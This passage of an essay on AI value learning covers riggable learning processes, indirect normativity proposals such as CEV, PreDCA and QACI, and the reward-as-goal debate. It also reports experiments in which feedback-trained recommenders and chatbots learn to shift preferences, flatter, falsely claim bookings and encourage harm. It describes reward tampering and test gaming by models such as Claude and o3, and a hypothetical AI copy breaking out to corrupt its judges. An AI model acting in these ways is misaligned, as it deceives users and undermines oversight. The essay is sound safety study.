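The bigger drawback is that the remedy assumes the human has a single, fixed $\theta$. Bob doesn't, because his values with his conspiracy theories differ from his values without them. Later research has mostly kept this assumption or only partly relaxed it. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles games with about $10^{400}$ possible sets of values, but still draws one of them at the start from a predefined distribution. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the human's preferences change from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins, so nothing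 the assistant does can affect what the human will want later. Under this condition, the paper gives efficient ways for both players to learn, which in the long run earn at least about 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned.

They also prove fundamental limits on learning to assist someone whose preferences can depend on earlier rounds. Those limits concern an opponent who picks the preferences to make learning as hard as possible, which real people don't do. But the positive results don't cover the river drug or Bob's conspiracy theories. An assistance game with a fixed $\theta$ removes the AI's reason to change people's values by assuming that the AI can't change them.

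Armstrong and colleagues point out a general drawback of uninfluenceable learning, which is that the designers have to settle a great deal before the AI runs. A learning process that people can modify while the AI is running is almost certainly riggable. If the goal depends on "asking a parent", the designers have to define "asking" and "parent" beforehand. It is much easier to tell an AI to obey whatever someone types into a box, but the AI can affect what they type.

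### A wrong model of human error

An AI that treats people's answers as evidence of their values needs to know how the two are related. The river AI discounted the leading question because it knew that four out of five swimmers would say "boats". The designers have to supply this relation. Everitt and colleagues point out that the AI can't learn it from data within its own model, because it never observes people's true values to compare with their answers.

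A common choice is to assume that people are roughly rational, so that they choose each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value to them. Suppose a villager who wants to swim knows that saying "boats" will get her the jetty, worth 0.1 to her, and saying "swimming" will get her the clean-up, worth 0.6. The probability that she says "boats" is then

$$\frac{e^{0.1\beta}}{e^{0.1\beta} + e^{0.6\beta}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.5\beta}},$$

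where a higher $\beta$ means a more rational person. Nothing in the formula refers to the wording of the question. Even at $\beta = 0$, where she answers at random, she says "boats" only half the time, so no value of $\beta$ (short of assuming that she prefers the worse result) can account for the 80 per cent who say it in reply to the leading question. Everitt and colleagues make the same objection in general: this model of human behaviour doesn't cover data that the agent has tampered with.

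More data can then make things worse. Suppose the villagers want to swim, the AI asks ten of them the leading question, and eight say "boats". If the AI believes that every answer is 90 per cent reliable however it words the question, each "boats" multiplies the odds in favour of boating by nine, and each "swimming" divides them by nine. The final odds are

$$9^{8-2} = 531{,}441 \text{ to } 1$$

in favour of boating. An AI with the correct model would reach the opposite conclusion with certainty, because villagers who want boats never answer "swimming", and two people did.

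So far this is only a mistake, and an AI can make it without trying to steer anyone. It may even choose the leading question to find out what the villagers want. If its designers believed that vivid questions get more accurate answers, and set the reliability of such questions at 95 per cent, the AI would value the leading question at 0.72 and the plain one at 0.69. It would then ask the leading question, and the villagers would get 0.55.

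The reason to steer comes back if the AI learns to *predict* answers but can't revise how it *interprets* them. After enough experience it knows that the leading question gets "boats" nine times out of ten. If a fixed rule still tells it that each answer is 90 per cent reliable, then the jetty is worth 0.82 after "boats", and the clean-up is worth 0.56 after "swimming". The leading question is worth

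$$0.9 \times 0.82 + 0.1 \times 0.56 = 0.79,$$

compared with 0.69 for the plain one. Before it asks, the AI gives boating a probability of 0.5, but it can foresee that the average will be 0.82 afterwards. This breaks conservation of expected ethics, and the process is riggable again, even though the designers told the AI that the villagers' goal was a settled fact.

A better model of people would help, but it is hard to get one from behaviour. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. An AI that already knows he hates anchovies can guess that he made a mistake. De Font-Reaulx argues that an AI should infer people's values from their other values as well as from their actions. Most people have never found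 a scorpion in their bedroom, but anyone who knows they value their health can tell that they wouldn't want one there. This approach might give the river AI some protection from its own leading questions. If the villagers care about fish and their children's health, a sudden enthusiasm for boats on a dirty river should look suspicious. But the AI also had to learn those other values from people, and it may have influenced that evidence too.

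Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to solve assistance games that doesn't require the human to be rational. The robot still needs some model of the human, and the model has to cover more than the action the robot sees. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains, what the robot concludes from an action depends on the human's entire policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. Making one paperclip and one staple could mean that she is nearly indifferent between them, that she is teaching the robot, or that she ran out of wire.

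A wrong model also affects how the AI responds to correction. Once it is sure that the villagers want boats, it may treat their protests at the jetty as confusion. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent is right to ignore a mistaken update, but that with the wrong model of human error it may also ignore a correct one. As a fallback, they suggest that the agent plan as if its learning process will never change, much as the correctable agent in the grid of rocks and diamonds ignored future changes to its settings. It then has no reason to stop people from replacing the process if they see it going wrong. But the villagers won't see the problem if the AI's questions have left them believing that they always wanted boats.

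## Can values be read from people in an imagined situation?

The river AI could mislead the villagers because it could talk to them, but it can't talk to people who exist only in a thought experiment. A designer might therefore define the villagers' values as what they would conclude in a specified situation that need never occur, such as a year of free time with good books, plenty of discussion and no AI. The AI would then act on that conclusion in the actual village. This approach is usually called indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

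### An answer that is already settled

Let $j^*$ be the villagers as they would be at the end of the imagined year. The AI's rule is then

$$U(w) = V(w, j^*).$$

The evaluator $j^*$ is hypothetical, as $j(w)$ was when each future's own inhabitants scored it, but unlike $j(w)$ it is the same in every candidate future. If the AI drugs the actual villagers, the villagers in the imagined year have still not taken the drug, so the AI gains nothing from a change of evaluator.

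Unlike the fixed evaluator $j_0$, $j^*$ can reflect knowledge that the actual villagers lack. An AI that used the present values of villagers who had grown used to the pollution left the river dirty. Suppose that during the imagined year they would visit other rivers, learn what tannery waste does to children, and then score the dirty river at 0.3 and the clean-up at 0.7. An AI that used $j^*$ would clean the river without having to persuade anyone first.

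What the villagers would conclude after a year of reading is meant to be a fixed fact, like the thousandth digit of π. The AI may not know it and may guess wrongly, but nothing the AI does in the village will change it. This works only if the definition starts from the villagers as they were at a date before the AI acts. If it started from the villagers as they were whenever the AI consulted it, the AI could drug them first and then work out what drugged people would conclude.

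Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the same idea from one person's point of view. $U(w)$ is how good I would judge $w$ to be after an idealised process of reflection, and the AI should choose the action $a$ for which $\mathbb{E}[U(w) \mid do(a)]$ is highest. It then raises the question of what "$do(a)$" means. The answer determines whether the AI can influence the imagined people after all.

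### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision to take box A from his volition, which is for box B because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was.

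Fred needs only one more fact to choose the right box. He would need far more to say what a powerful AI should do, since in Yudkowsky's example he is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. Educating him would take years, and small differences in those years would lead him to different answers. Yudkowsky therefore suggests tracking three things that make an extrapolation less trustworthy:

- Spread is how unpredictable the result is.
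- Muddle is self-contradiction, for instance wanting a banana only as long as one doesn't have it.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

Coherent extrapolated volition applies this to everyone. It is what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The clause about the people we wish we were covers cases like Fred, who hates Steve and has decided to kill him, telling himself that he is protecting others. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If he became that person, he would be horrified by his plan, so killing Steve is not part of his volition. Growing up together matters because people learn from each other, and a person who reasoned alone in a padded cell might reach very different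 conclusions.

The AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. It weighs how strong and clear those wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a mild and muddled one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves will probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That may be a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but it is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake. Later in the paper, Yudkowsky reconsiders building these rules in from the start, because they could make the programmers' mistakes too hard to undo.

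He intends the first version of the AI only as a way to find out what people want in its place. If humanity's extrapolated wish is not to have such an AI, it should replace itself or shut down. It should also stop, or call a programmer, if people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate.

One part of the proposal threatens the independence of $j^*$. The AI is supposed to check whether people will come to regret its actions, but those actions will affect whether they do. Yudkowsky was still working on this "order-of-evaluation problem", which he feared could become an infinite recursion. If the extrapolation includes the effects of the AI's actions on people, $j^*$ varies with $w$, and the AI again has a reason to change people. To avoid this, the designers would have to extrapolate people's development without the AI, even though the designers most need to know people's wishes about the AI.

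### Christiano's virtual terminal

Yudkowsky described his definition as poetry and left most of the engineering questions open. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tried to state such a goal precisely. He did not think this solved the problem of controlling AI, but he claimed that, as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

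The construction starts with data collected about a real person, which it uses to specify a mathematical model of how that person would respond to new experiences. It then places the modelled person in a virtual environment, with a computer to help them and an enormous amount of time to think. The modelled person eventually enters a formal definition of utility at a virtual terminal, and the AI maximises utility under that definition.

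This program would take far too long to run, but nobody has to run it. It works as a definition, and the AI has to reason about its output, as a mathematician can reason about a number too large to write down. The output doesn't have to be a rule for scoring worlds. The person could define a single number that depends on the actual world, such as the number of fish in the river in 2050, and the AI would try to make that number large.

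Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on decision theory, warned that if the AI's goal is whatever the imagined person defines, the AI might use what he called acausal control to make that person choose a definition that is easy to maximise. On further thought, he considered this a strong argument against indirect normativity as a whole.

One reply was that the AI can't control a program that doesn't listen to it. Designers sometimes propose keeping an AI in a box, whereas the imagined person should keep the AI out by taking no input from it and avoiding running a copy of it. On this view, the AI is supposed to affect the number by acting on the world, but not by influencing the person who decides what the number is.

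The deliberation is supposed to be independent of the AI, but Christiano's side of the exchange makes that harder to maintain. He expected the deliberators to let the AI in once they were powerful enough, because they control it through a definition that refers to its behaviour. In response, Dai suggested that they might partly simulate the AI to see what it would do under each definition they were considering. That would be a sensible precaution, but it would also bring the AI into the deliberation.

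### Kosoy's precursors

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of agents, proposes to avoid the long deliberation and take the AI's values from agents that existed before it. Her proposal, PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory in which every hypothesis about the universe implies which programs, including human minds, the universe is running.

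A precursor is an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing. More exactly, an agent $H$ is a precursor of the AI $G$ if there is some policy $\sigma$ such that, if $H$ had followed $\sigma$, nothing would ever have run $G$'s code. The engineer who pressed the start button is a precursor. Her cat might be one too, because it could have gnawed through the cable, and so might even distant aliens, who could have invaded long ago.

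The AI therefore needs to classify the precursors. Kosoy suggests giving the AI a rough scientific model of humans and having it look for the agent with the closest causal connection to itself. The engineer can see every symbol on the screen, and her actions reach the AI almost at once, whereas an alien's would take years.

Once the AI has found Alice, it works out which utility function her program pursues. It looks for one that her behaviour serves well, but counts complicated functions as less likely. Suppose Alice takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket. A wish for exactly these four things in this order would fit her choices perfectly, but a wish for red things also fits and is simpler. The AI considers Alice's whole program, including what she would have chosen from baskets she never saw, so it has more evidence than a record of her choices would provide.

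Imagined situations therefore help to reveal the engineer's values, but those values belong to a real person at a time before the AI began to act. If the AI later drugged her or took her apart, that would not change the program that ran before. The AI also could not raise its score by creating people who are easy to please, because an agent that exists only as a result of the AI's actions can't be a precursor.

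Kosoy acknowledges several weaknesses. Nobody yet has a good enough classifier, and the definition of a precursor may have serious flaws. For instance, if a hypothesis implies that the engineer created the AI, then supposing that she didn't create it contradicts the hypothesis, and the result has no clear meaning in the theory. Kosoy suggests using vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave the engineer's choice open. Also, once the AI is confident that it has found the right person and utility function, it will defer to her only as far as that function recommends.

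*A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* expects the users' values to include leaving many decisions to future people, so the result need not be a narrow lock-in. But it argues that those users would still permanently influence the future in subtler ways. Kosoy thinks some lock-in is inevitable and is trying to find the best kind.

### Leake's question and answer

Tamsin Leake, of the research group Orthogonal, doubted that mathematics could reliably pick out the part of a person's mind that matters. Leake's alternative, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), uses one real exchange with a user as the starting point for many imaginary ones.

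1. The AI generates a large random text file, which Leake calls the question, and sends it to the user's computer.
2. The user reads the file, thinks about it for a day and sends back another file, the answer. The AI does nothing in the meantime.
3. The AI starts to pursue a goal that depends on what the user *would* have answered if the first file had contained something else.

The imaginary file might contain a request for a utility function that represents human values. A day is hardly long enough to produce one, but the user can answer with notes, which become the next imaginary question. The same user, at the start of the same day, then continues the work. The chain ends when an answer begins with an agreed phrase and gives the result in formal mathematics. The user could also request fifty chains on different ideas, and one more to compare the results.

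All the actual events that matter happen before the AI starts to act. Drugging the user a week later doesn't change how they would have answered the day before it started. Leake also expects the AI to want to predict the answers accurately, since its goal is defined by what the user would really have said.

To make the goal precise, the designers have to specify which part of the physical world is the question, and what the world would have been like with a different one. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, use a pair of programs. One program, $f$, splits a state of the world $\omega$ into the file $b$ and everything else, $\tau$. The other, $g$, puts a world back together with a new file $b'$:

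$$f(\omega) = (b, \tau), \qquad \omega' = g(b', \tau).$$

The result $\omega'$ should have the same user in the same room, with a different file on the screen. Many pairs of programs could do this, including some that also change the user. Leake and Persson give more weight to pairs that are simple and fast, and to altered worlds that share more of their past with the original.

The definition also guards against forgery. Somebody could plant copies of the question elsewhere, so the definition selects the copies nearest in time to where the real file should be. An imaginary answer must begin with a code computed from the answer and the question, which makes it hard to forge for someone who doesn't know the question. The final answer scores each possible action from 0 to 1, and the AI takes a single action, which could be to start another program.

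Leake thinks the AI can't hack the earlier user, "barring weird acausal stuff". One suggested extension gives the imaginary user a powerful calculator, with the AI running the programs and returning the results. The user might finish the work much sooner, but Leake's assurance would be weaker because the AI would be supplying part of the evidence for its own goal.

### A copy of the AI among its judges

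Abram Demski objects that an AI might influence even people who are only imagined. Suppose an AI aims to do what an ideal society would decide after long deliberation. It can't simulate that society in full, so it has to estimate the decision. Researchers call this logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the result of a calculation that the AI can't complete.

Suppose the people in the ideal society realise that they are part of a thought experiment and that their decision will guide an AI in the real world. To understand that world, they build a simulation of it, which includes an exact copy of the AI. Suppose also that this copy can break out of the simulation and take control of the society's decision.

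The copy runs the same program as the actual AI and has the same information, so they make the same choice. If the actual AI decides to break out of any simulation it might be in, the copy does too, and can make the society choose values that are easy to satisfy. The AI therefore predicts a different verdict when it considers breaking out than when it considers doing its job, even though the actual village has no causal effect on the imagined society.

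For the river AI, suppose that the uncorrupted verdict scores a clean river at 0.8, and that the AI can reach this by doing its job. If it tries to break out, the actual river gets less attention and would score only 0.7 by the same verdict. But a corrupted society would declare every possible river perfect, with a score of 1. Let $q$ be the probability that the society contains a copy able to take control. The AI will try to break out if

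$$q \times 1 + (1-q) \times 0.7 > 0.8,$$

which requires $q$ to be above one-third. The attempt makes the actual river worse, but it pays because of what it implies about the imagined society.

In general, the AI is choosing $a$ to maximise

$$\sum_u P(u \mid a)\, \mathbb{E}[u(w) \mid a],$$

where $u$ ranges over the utility functions that the society might choose. The trouble comes from the first factor. The designers wanted the AI to treat the verdict as settled, but $P(u \mid a)$ changes with the action. The AI is part of its world, like the agents that Demski and Garrabrant describe, but here it is also part of its own utility function.

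Demski notes that one could try to prevent the society from discovering its purpose or building copies of the AI, but he would rather the AI's safety not depend on what people do in the thought experiment. Those people would also have good reasons to build the simulation, as Dai's suggestion showed.

His suggested reply is that the AI should ignore any influence its choice has on its estimate of its utility function. It should count only its influence on the actual world. In the formula, $P(u)$ replaces $P(u \mid a)$:

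$$\sum_u P(u)\, \mathbb{E}[u(w) \mid a].$$

Let $p$ be the probability, now independent of the action, that the verdict is corrupt. The AI scores $p + 0.8(1-p)$ if it does its job and $p + 0.7(1-p)$ if it tries to break out, so it does its job unless it is certain that the verdict is corrupt. Its copy reasons in the same way and has no reason to break out either.

The reply belongs with the indifference methods, which stop an AI from gaining by a change of goal. Demski also notes that it resembles causal decision theory, under which an agent judges an action by what it would cause and ignores what it merely indicates. The AI's choice doesn't cause the imagined verdict, so under causal decision theory the AI should treat the verdict as given.

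But many researchers think causal decision theory leads to bad choices when an AI interacts with its copies. Suppose two exact copies of an AI can each take one point or give the other three. Taking adds a point whatever the other does, so copies that follow causal decision theory both take and get one point each, when they would have got three each by giving. Designers who want the AI to cooperate with its copies in the actual world would have to make it take account of correlation there but ignore it when estimating its goal. It isn't obvious how to do both if the verdict depends on how the deliberators expect the AI to behave.

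Demski is cautious about such repairs. When an agent wants to tamper with its reward, designers can punish tampering or make the agent believe that tampering is impossible. He thinks this is the wrong approach, because an agent that applies its utility function directly to predicted futures has no motive to tamper. He does not see an equally clean design change that would remove the motive here, so ignoring the correlation may be closer to a patch than a solution.

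Arbital's proposal would have the AI work out decision theory, and *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* suggests that the imagined user could choose the decision theory. But the AI needs some rule for acting before it knows the user's answer. If that first rule gives it an incentive to corrupt the answer, it can't rely on the answer to correct the rule.

### Different situations, different answers

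Even if no copy of the AI gets in, the verdict may depend heavily on details of the imagined situation. Critics of coherent extrapolated volition have pointed out that a person's mood when hearing an argument, or the order in which they hear arguments, could determine which ones they come to trust. Designers also have to choose how to make someone more intelligent, because there is no standard way to do it. And different experiences may give a person different values, so the imagined situation may partly create the values that the AI was supposed to find.

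Yudkowsky anticipated some of this. He allows that different satisfactory starting definitions might lead to different stable results, in which case the programmers' choice would determine the result. He also suggests that the AI could survey many definitions and look for one that is clearly best. But the AI would need a standard to compare them, and that standard would come from one of the starting definitions.

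The designers can therefore steer the villagers, much as the river AI did with its leading question. A designer who likes boats might fill the imaginary library with books about sailing. The villagers could read and argue for as long as they liked, and the AI would follow their conclusion, but they might have reached a different one with another library.

Defenders reply that the AI doesn't need a unique answer. If the designers specify a hundred reasonable situations, the villagers might reject the drug in 98, prefer swimming in 55, and prefer boats in 45. The AI could then rule out the drug and leave the actual villagers to decide between swimming and boats. One defender imagines a thousand copies of Christiano who live together comfortably and debate until a large majority supports a plan. Small differences at the start might lead to very different plans, but this defender would be content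 with one drawn at random.

That reply is persuasive if the people who will have to live with the verdicts can accept nearly all of them. Critics doubt that people's values would be so similar after long reflection, since small differences might grow. One compromise is to extrapolate only a moderate distance, say to someone twice as intelligent with ten times as long to think, and to stop before the results begin to diverge. The AI would give up some possible moral progress in return for a more stable answer.

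### Deliberators and models that fail

A long deliberation also gives people more time to go wrong. Christiano's imagined person might go mad, fall for a bad argument, or write a dangerous program on the virtual computer and lose control of it. In Leake's chain, no user works for more than a day, but each depends on the notes left by the one before. Suppose that each day has one chance in a thousand of introducing a serious mistake that nobody later notices. Over 2,000 days, the probability of at least one such mistake is

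$$1 - 0.999^{2000} \approx 0.86.$$

The mistakes in the fifty separate chains are probably not independent, because all the users are copies of the same person on the same day and probably share the same blind spots. This makes having many chains less helpful.

The AI's model of the person may also be wrong. Christiano's proposal derives this model from data, and many models could fit the same data. Some could be hypotheses in which other agents simulate everything the AI sees to influence what it does. Such a hypothesis might be simpler than the true physical history, so an AI that favours simple explanations could give it substantial weight. Kosoy's classifier is meant to detect these cases. The AI discards any hypothesis containing a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI.

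It is also unclear whether a real AI could work with such an abstract goal. Dai questioned whether an AI capable of acquiring power could reason about Christiano's definition, and Christiano came to regard this as a basic concern. Training usually relies on feedback about how well a system has done, but nobody can run the imagined deliberation to provide that feedback. Kosoy suspected that computational complexity made pursuing arbitrary goals of this kind fundamentally infeasible.

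Christiano is less pessimistic. He thinks a person could do their best to maximise the output of a reflective process too complicated to simulate. They could gather resources and protect themselves while they learned more about what that output would be. Still, he treats the approach as a backup in case methods with more direct feedback fail.

### The lives of the imagined people

If the AI estimates the verdict by simulating people in enough detail, the simulated people may be conscious. Any pain they felt would then be real, and the AI might harm a great many of them to find out what is good for everyone else. Writers on AI safety call this mind crime. Kosoy accepts that an AI that builds detailed models of people is very prone to it, and says Christiano's approach isn't immune either.

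Even Leake's modest design could involve about 274 years of simulated human life, if it ran fifty chains of 2,000 days each. Every simulated day begins with a user who remembers an ordinary life and expects to go home in the evening. If the AI stops the simulation once it has the answer, that user never gets home. Some people would regard this as killing the simulated user, and others as no worse than losing the memory of a day, since the actual user lives on.

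The definition doesn't require any of this. An AI can predict that Ruth would refuse a poisoned drink without simulating a mind that tastes it, and Leake expects the AI to make rough guesses where they are good enough. But the proposals are most useful for questions nobody can answer yet, where rough guesses are least reliable. The AI may have to choose between a crude prediction of what people would conclude and a detailed simulation that someone has to live through.

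Leake argues that a well-designed AI would care about its own computations as it cares about the rest of the world, so an AI with the right values would avoid mistreating the people inside them. But the AI starts the simulations to learn what matters, and until it has, it may not know that the simulated people count. Designers could reduce the risk by limiting the detail of the simulations from the start, or by asking the actual user beforehand what they would accept. Even a willing user, though, would be consenting on behalf of simulated people who might change their minds during the day.

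## Does the argument hold for AI systems trained on human approval?

Hibbard's agent and the river AI use an explicit utility function to compare futures. Developers of today's chatbots instead train a neural network to predict text, then adjust it so that the replies people rate highly become more likely. Nobody writes down $V(w, j)$, and the finished chatbot may never compare whole futures, so an argument about what a maximising AI would choose doesn't automatically apply to it.

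However, the evaluator changes during the conversation. Someone who clicks "thumbs up" has just read the reply, and judges it with whatever beliefs, mood and tastes the conversation has left them with.

### From choosing to training

Changing people can raise a chatbot's ratings, just as it raised the river AI's score. But the river AI chose the action with the highest predicted score, whereas training makes a chatbot more likely to repeat behaviour that earned approval.

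That can be enough to produce flattery. Suppose a chatbot in Ruth's village flatters people in 1 per cent of its replies. They approve of 90 per cent of the flattering replies and 60 per cent of the honest ones. After each round, the developers keep the approved replies and train the chatbot to imitate them. This multiplies the odds of flattery by $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$, so after $n$ rounds they are

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 1.5^{\,n}.$$

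The chatbot flatters people in 57 per cent of its replies after 12 rounds of training and 97 per cent after 20, although it need not predict approval or aim for it. Training can only reinforce what the system already does at least occasionally, so the chatbot would not have learned to flatter people if it had never done so before. A planning AI, by contrast, could choose a drug that nobody had ever tried.

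The result also depends on which ratings the developers count. Suppose another habit annoys users at first, so that only 30 per cent approve, but makes them so easy to please that they approve of 95 per cent of later replies. If the developers credit each reply only with its own rating, the odds of this habit halve every round. If they also credit it with the next nine ratings, the habit gets $0.3 + 9 \times 0.95 = 8.85$ approvals, against 6 for honest replies, and it spreads. A habit that pleases people immediately and also changes them will spread under either rule, but the change is only a side effect when each reply is credited with its own rating alone.

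### Does reward become the goal?

Abram Demski's "hard problem of wireheading" is to make an AI want to satisfy people without giving it a reason to make them easy to satisfy. Alex Turner, who also objects to AIs that aim for high marks from a grader, replied in the comments that this problem rests on a misunderstanding of reinforcement learning. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) describes reward as a signal that changes a network during training, and in many setups "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If developers reward a robot for picking up rubbish, they strengthen whatever led it to recognise the rubbish, go to it and put it away. The resulting robot may care about rubbish without caring about reward.

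On this view, developers should not treat the reward function as the trained system's utility function. They should ask which sequence of rewards would build good values into the system, and worry less about finding a formula that stops it from manipulating its judges. Turner is confident that skilful training on human feedback can build in such values.

Demski agreed that reinforcement learning doesn't produce reward-seekers by definition, but he worries that feedback can't penalise a system for pursuing the feedback itself. Ruth's chatbot could have two equally competent versions, one that tries to inform her and one that tries to get her approval. They behave alike and get the same ratings when she approves of accurate answers, but the second gets a better rating when she would prefer a comforting answer. Her ratings therefore never favour the version that tries to inform her.

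If the developers add examples that penalise flattery, whoever labels those examples becomes part of the process that produces the ratings, so a chatbot that pursues high ratings has a reason to satisfy the labeller too. Demski similarly points out that an AI trained with examples not to alter its own reward circuits might manipulate people instead.

Turner answered that the timing of rewards may matter more than their content. An AI might come to care about making diamonds before it knows it is being trained. By the time it learns about its training, its concern for diamonds already leads to high rewards. Training then has little left to correct, so thoughts about reward may never gain much influence. Demski disagreed, with low confidence. He suspected that large networks contain something like all the competing tendencies from the start, in which case the order of the evidence makes little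 difference. He thought this more likely for language models than for systems trained purely by reinforcement.

The two arguments are partly compatible. Demski shows that ratings alone can't eliminate approval-seeking, but a tendency that training fails to penalise may still never develop. Turner shows that a system can earn rewards without wanting them, but doesn't show that this will happen. His essay also covers only training methods that adjust behaviour directly, without a model of the world. Critics reply that people use such a model to plan their important decisions, and that any highly capable AI will too. If an AI plans by predicting its reward, as some do, reward is its goal by design.

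In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner moves a little towards his critics. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously. He says he had not fully appreciated how much language models learn before reinforcement learning begins. Their training text already describes reward and AIs that pursue it, so reinforcement learning could strengthen an existing tendency.

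### Evidence that would decide between them

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues state in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that if an AI can tamper with its reward, its optimal strategy for maximising reward is to do so and protect itself. This doesn't show that training produces an AI that maximises reward. They also warn that an AI can behave as intended throughout training while learning a different goal.

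Turner proposes a more direct test. Researchers would give a trained system a clear choice between doing its task and getting more reward without doing it. He would count his prediction as wrong if a system chose the reward more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks, and did so by interfering with the reward signal. The behaviour would also have to come from ordinary training, without instructions to maximise reward or examples of doing so.

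The nearest existing evidence supports him. The AI company Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude by gradual steps towards rewriting its own reward function, and by Turner's account Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But a system might leave its reward function alone either because it doesn't care about reward or because tampering rarely occurs to it. Claude's written reasoning doesn't show whether it cares about reward, because "to get higher reward" might describe its goal or might loosely mean "to do well".

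AI systems much more often find an unintended way to score well, for instance by writing the expected answers into a program so that it passes its tests. Turner treats this as a separate phenomenon. In the comments on his post, one reader argued that OpenAI's o3 did want something close to reward, since it wanted to "solve the task" and would tamper with the tests to do it. Another asked why anyone's plans should depend on whether an AI wanted reward itself or only did what would produce it. One answer was that developers have more reason to protect the reward function if they expect an AI to want reward itself.

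A chatbot that learns from ratings could have any of three goals: a recorded thumbs-up, Ruth being pleased, or what is good for her. Suppose a software fault records a thumbs-up whenever a reply contains the word "lantern". A chatbot with the first goal would use the word in every reply. One with the second would ignore the fault, but would keep bad news about her health from her if it could. One with the third would tell her the news. Turner's test separates the first goal from the other two. But both the first and the second would give a chatbot that plans ahead a reason to change Ruth, so the argument could still apply even if his prediction is right.

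### Recommender systems in simulation

Researchers tested the argument on recommender systems before they tested it on chatbots. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation in which each user's preferences and each item of content are directions on a circle. A user with preferences $u_t$ gets value $u_t^{\top} x_t$ from an item $x_t$, which is highest when the two directions match. All users start with preferences near 130°. At each of ten steps, the recommender shows them a selection, they usually choose something that suits them, and their preferences drift towards ones that would be better satisfied by what they expect to see.

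Users choose more predictably near 80° and much more predictably near 270°. Predictable users are easier to serve, so a recommender can gain by moving people to those regions. One myopic recommender considered only the next choice, while the other used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole period. Carroll and colleagues then used three measures to score what the users had consumed.

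| Recommender | Score by users' preferences at the time | Score by their initial preferences | Score by the preferences they would have had with random content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first column uses a moving evaluator and the second a fixed one. In the first, the long-term recommender beats the myopic one by 1.78. This gain splits in two, as the gain from the river drug did:

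$$1.78 = -2.07 + 3.85.$$

The long-term recommender scored 2.07 lower by the users' initial preferences, but it more than offset this by moving users further towards preferences that gave its recommendations higher scores. Making the recommender myopic reduced this shift but did not eliminate it.

The penalised versions were rewarded for all three scores instead of only the first. The long-term recommender then gave up some engagement and did far better on the other two measures. A real company couldn't calculate the penalty directly, because it sees people's clicks but not their preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained a model to infer preferences from records of earlier interactions, and used it to train new recommenders. The penalised one scored a total of 15.52 across the three measures and the unpenalised one 3.36. The learned model estimated these totals at 15.15 and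 7.17, so it ranked the recommenders correctly but greatly underestimated the harm the worse one did.

The experiment shows that an AI trained with ordinary reinforcement learning can learn to increase its reward by changing people's preferences. But the researchers deliberately chose a setting in which this would happen, and they took their rule for how preferences change from an economic theory. They note that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

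### Chatbots that learn from simulated ratings

AI companies have reasons to train chatbots on their users' ratings. The ratings are free, satisfied users come back, and training can adapt the chatbot to different people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what else this training might teach a chatbot. The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked with users simulated by other language models, and these users rated the conversations. The researchers then trained the model to produce more of what earned good ratings and less of what earned bad ones. The conversations started from about 128,000 different prompts in four kinds of situation.

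- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of support for it. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In conversations about bookings, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this and disliked hearing about errors. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk them out of the trip.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
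- In political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever users seemed to believe, however extreme.

These habits appeared within a few rounds, even though the model could find them only through small random variations in its replies. They also appeared in larger models from another family, Gemma-2. The same process of selection spread flattery in Ruth's village.

The advice conversations come closest to the argument about changing people. A user who took the harmful step had a good experience, and the resulting mood could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. So the chatbot gained by changing what the user did, because this changed how the user later judged it. Williams and colleagues admit that the setup is unrealistic. The chatbot also changed only a simulated person's action and mood within a two-step conversation, not their lasting values.

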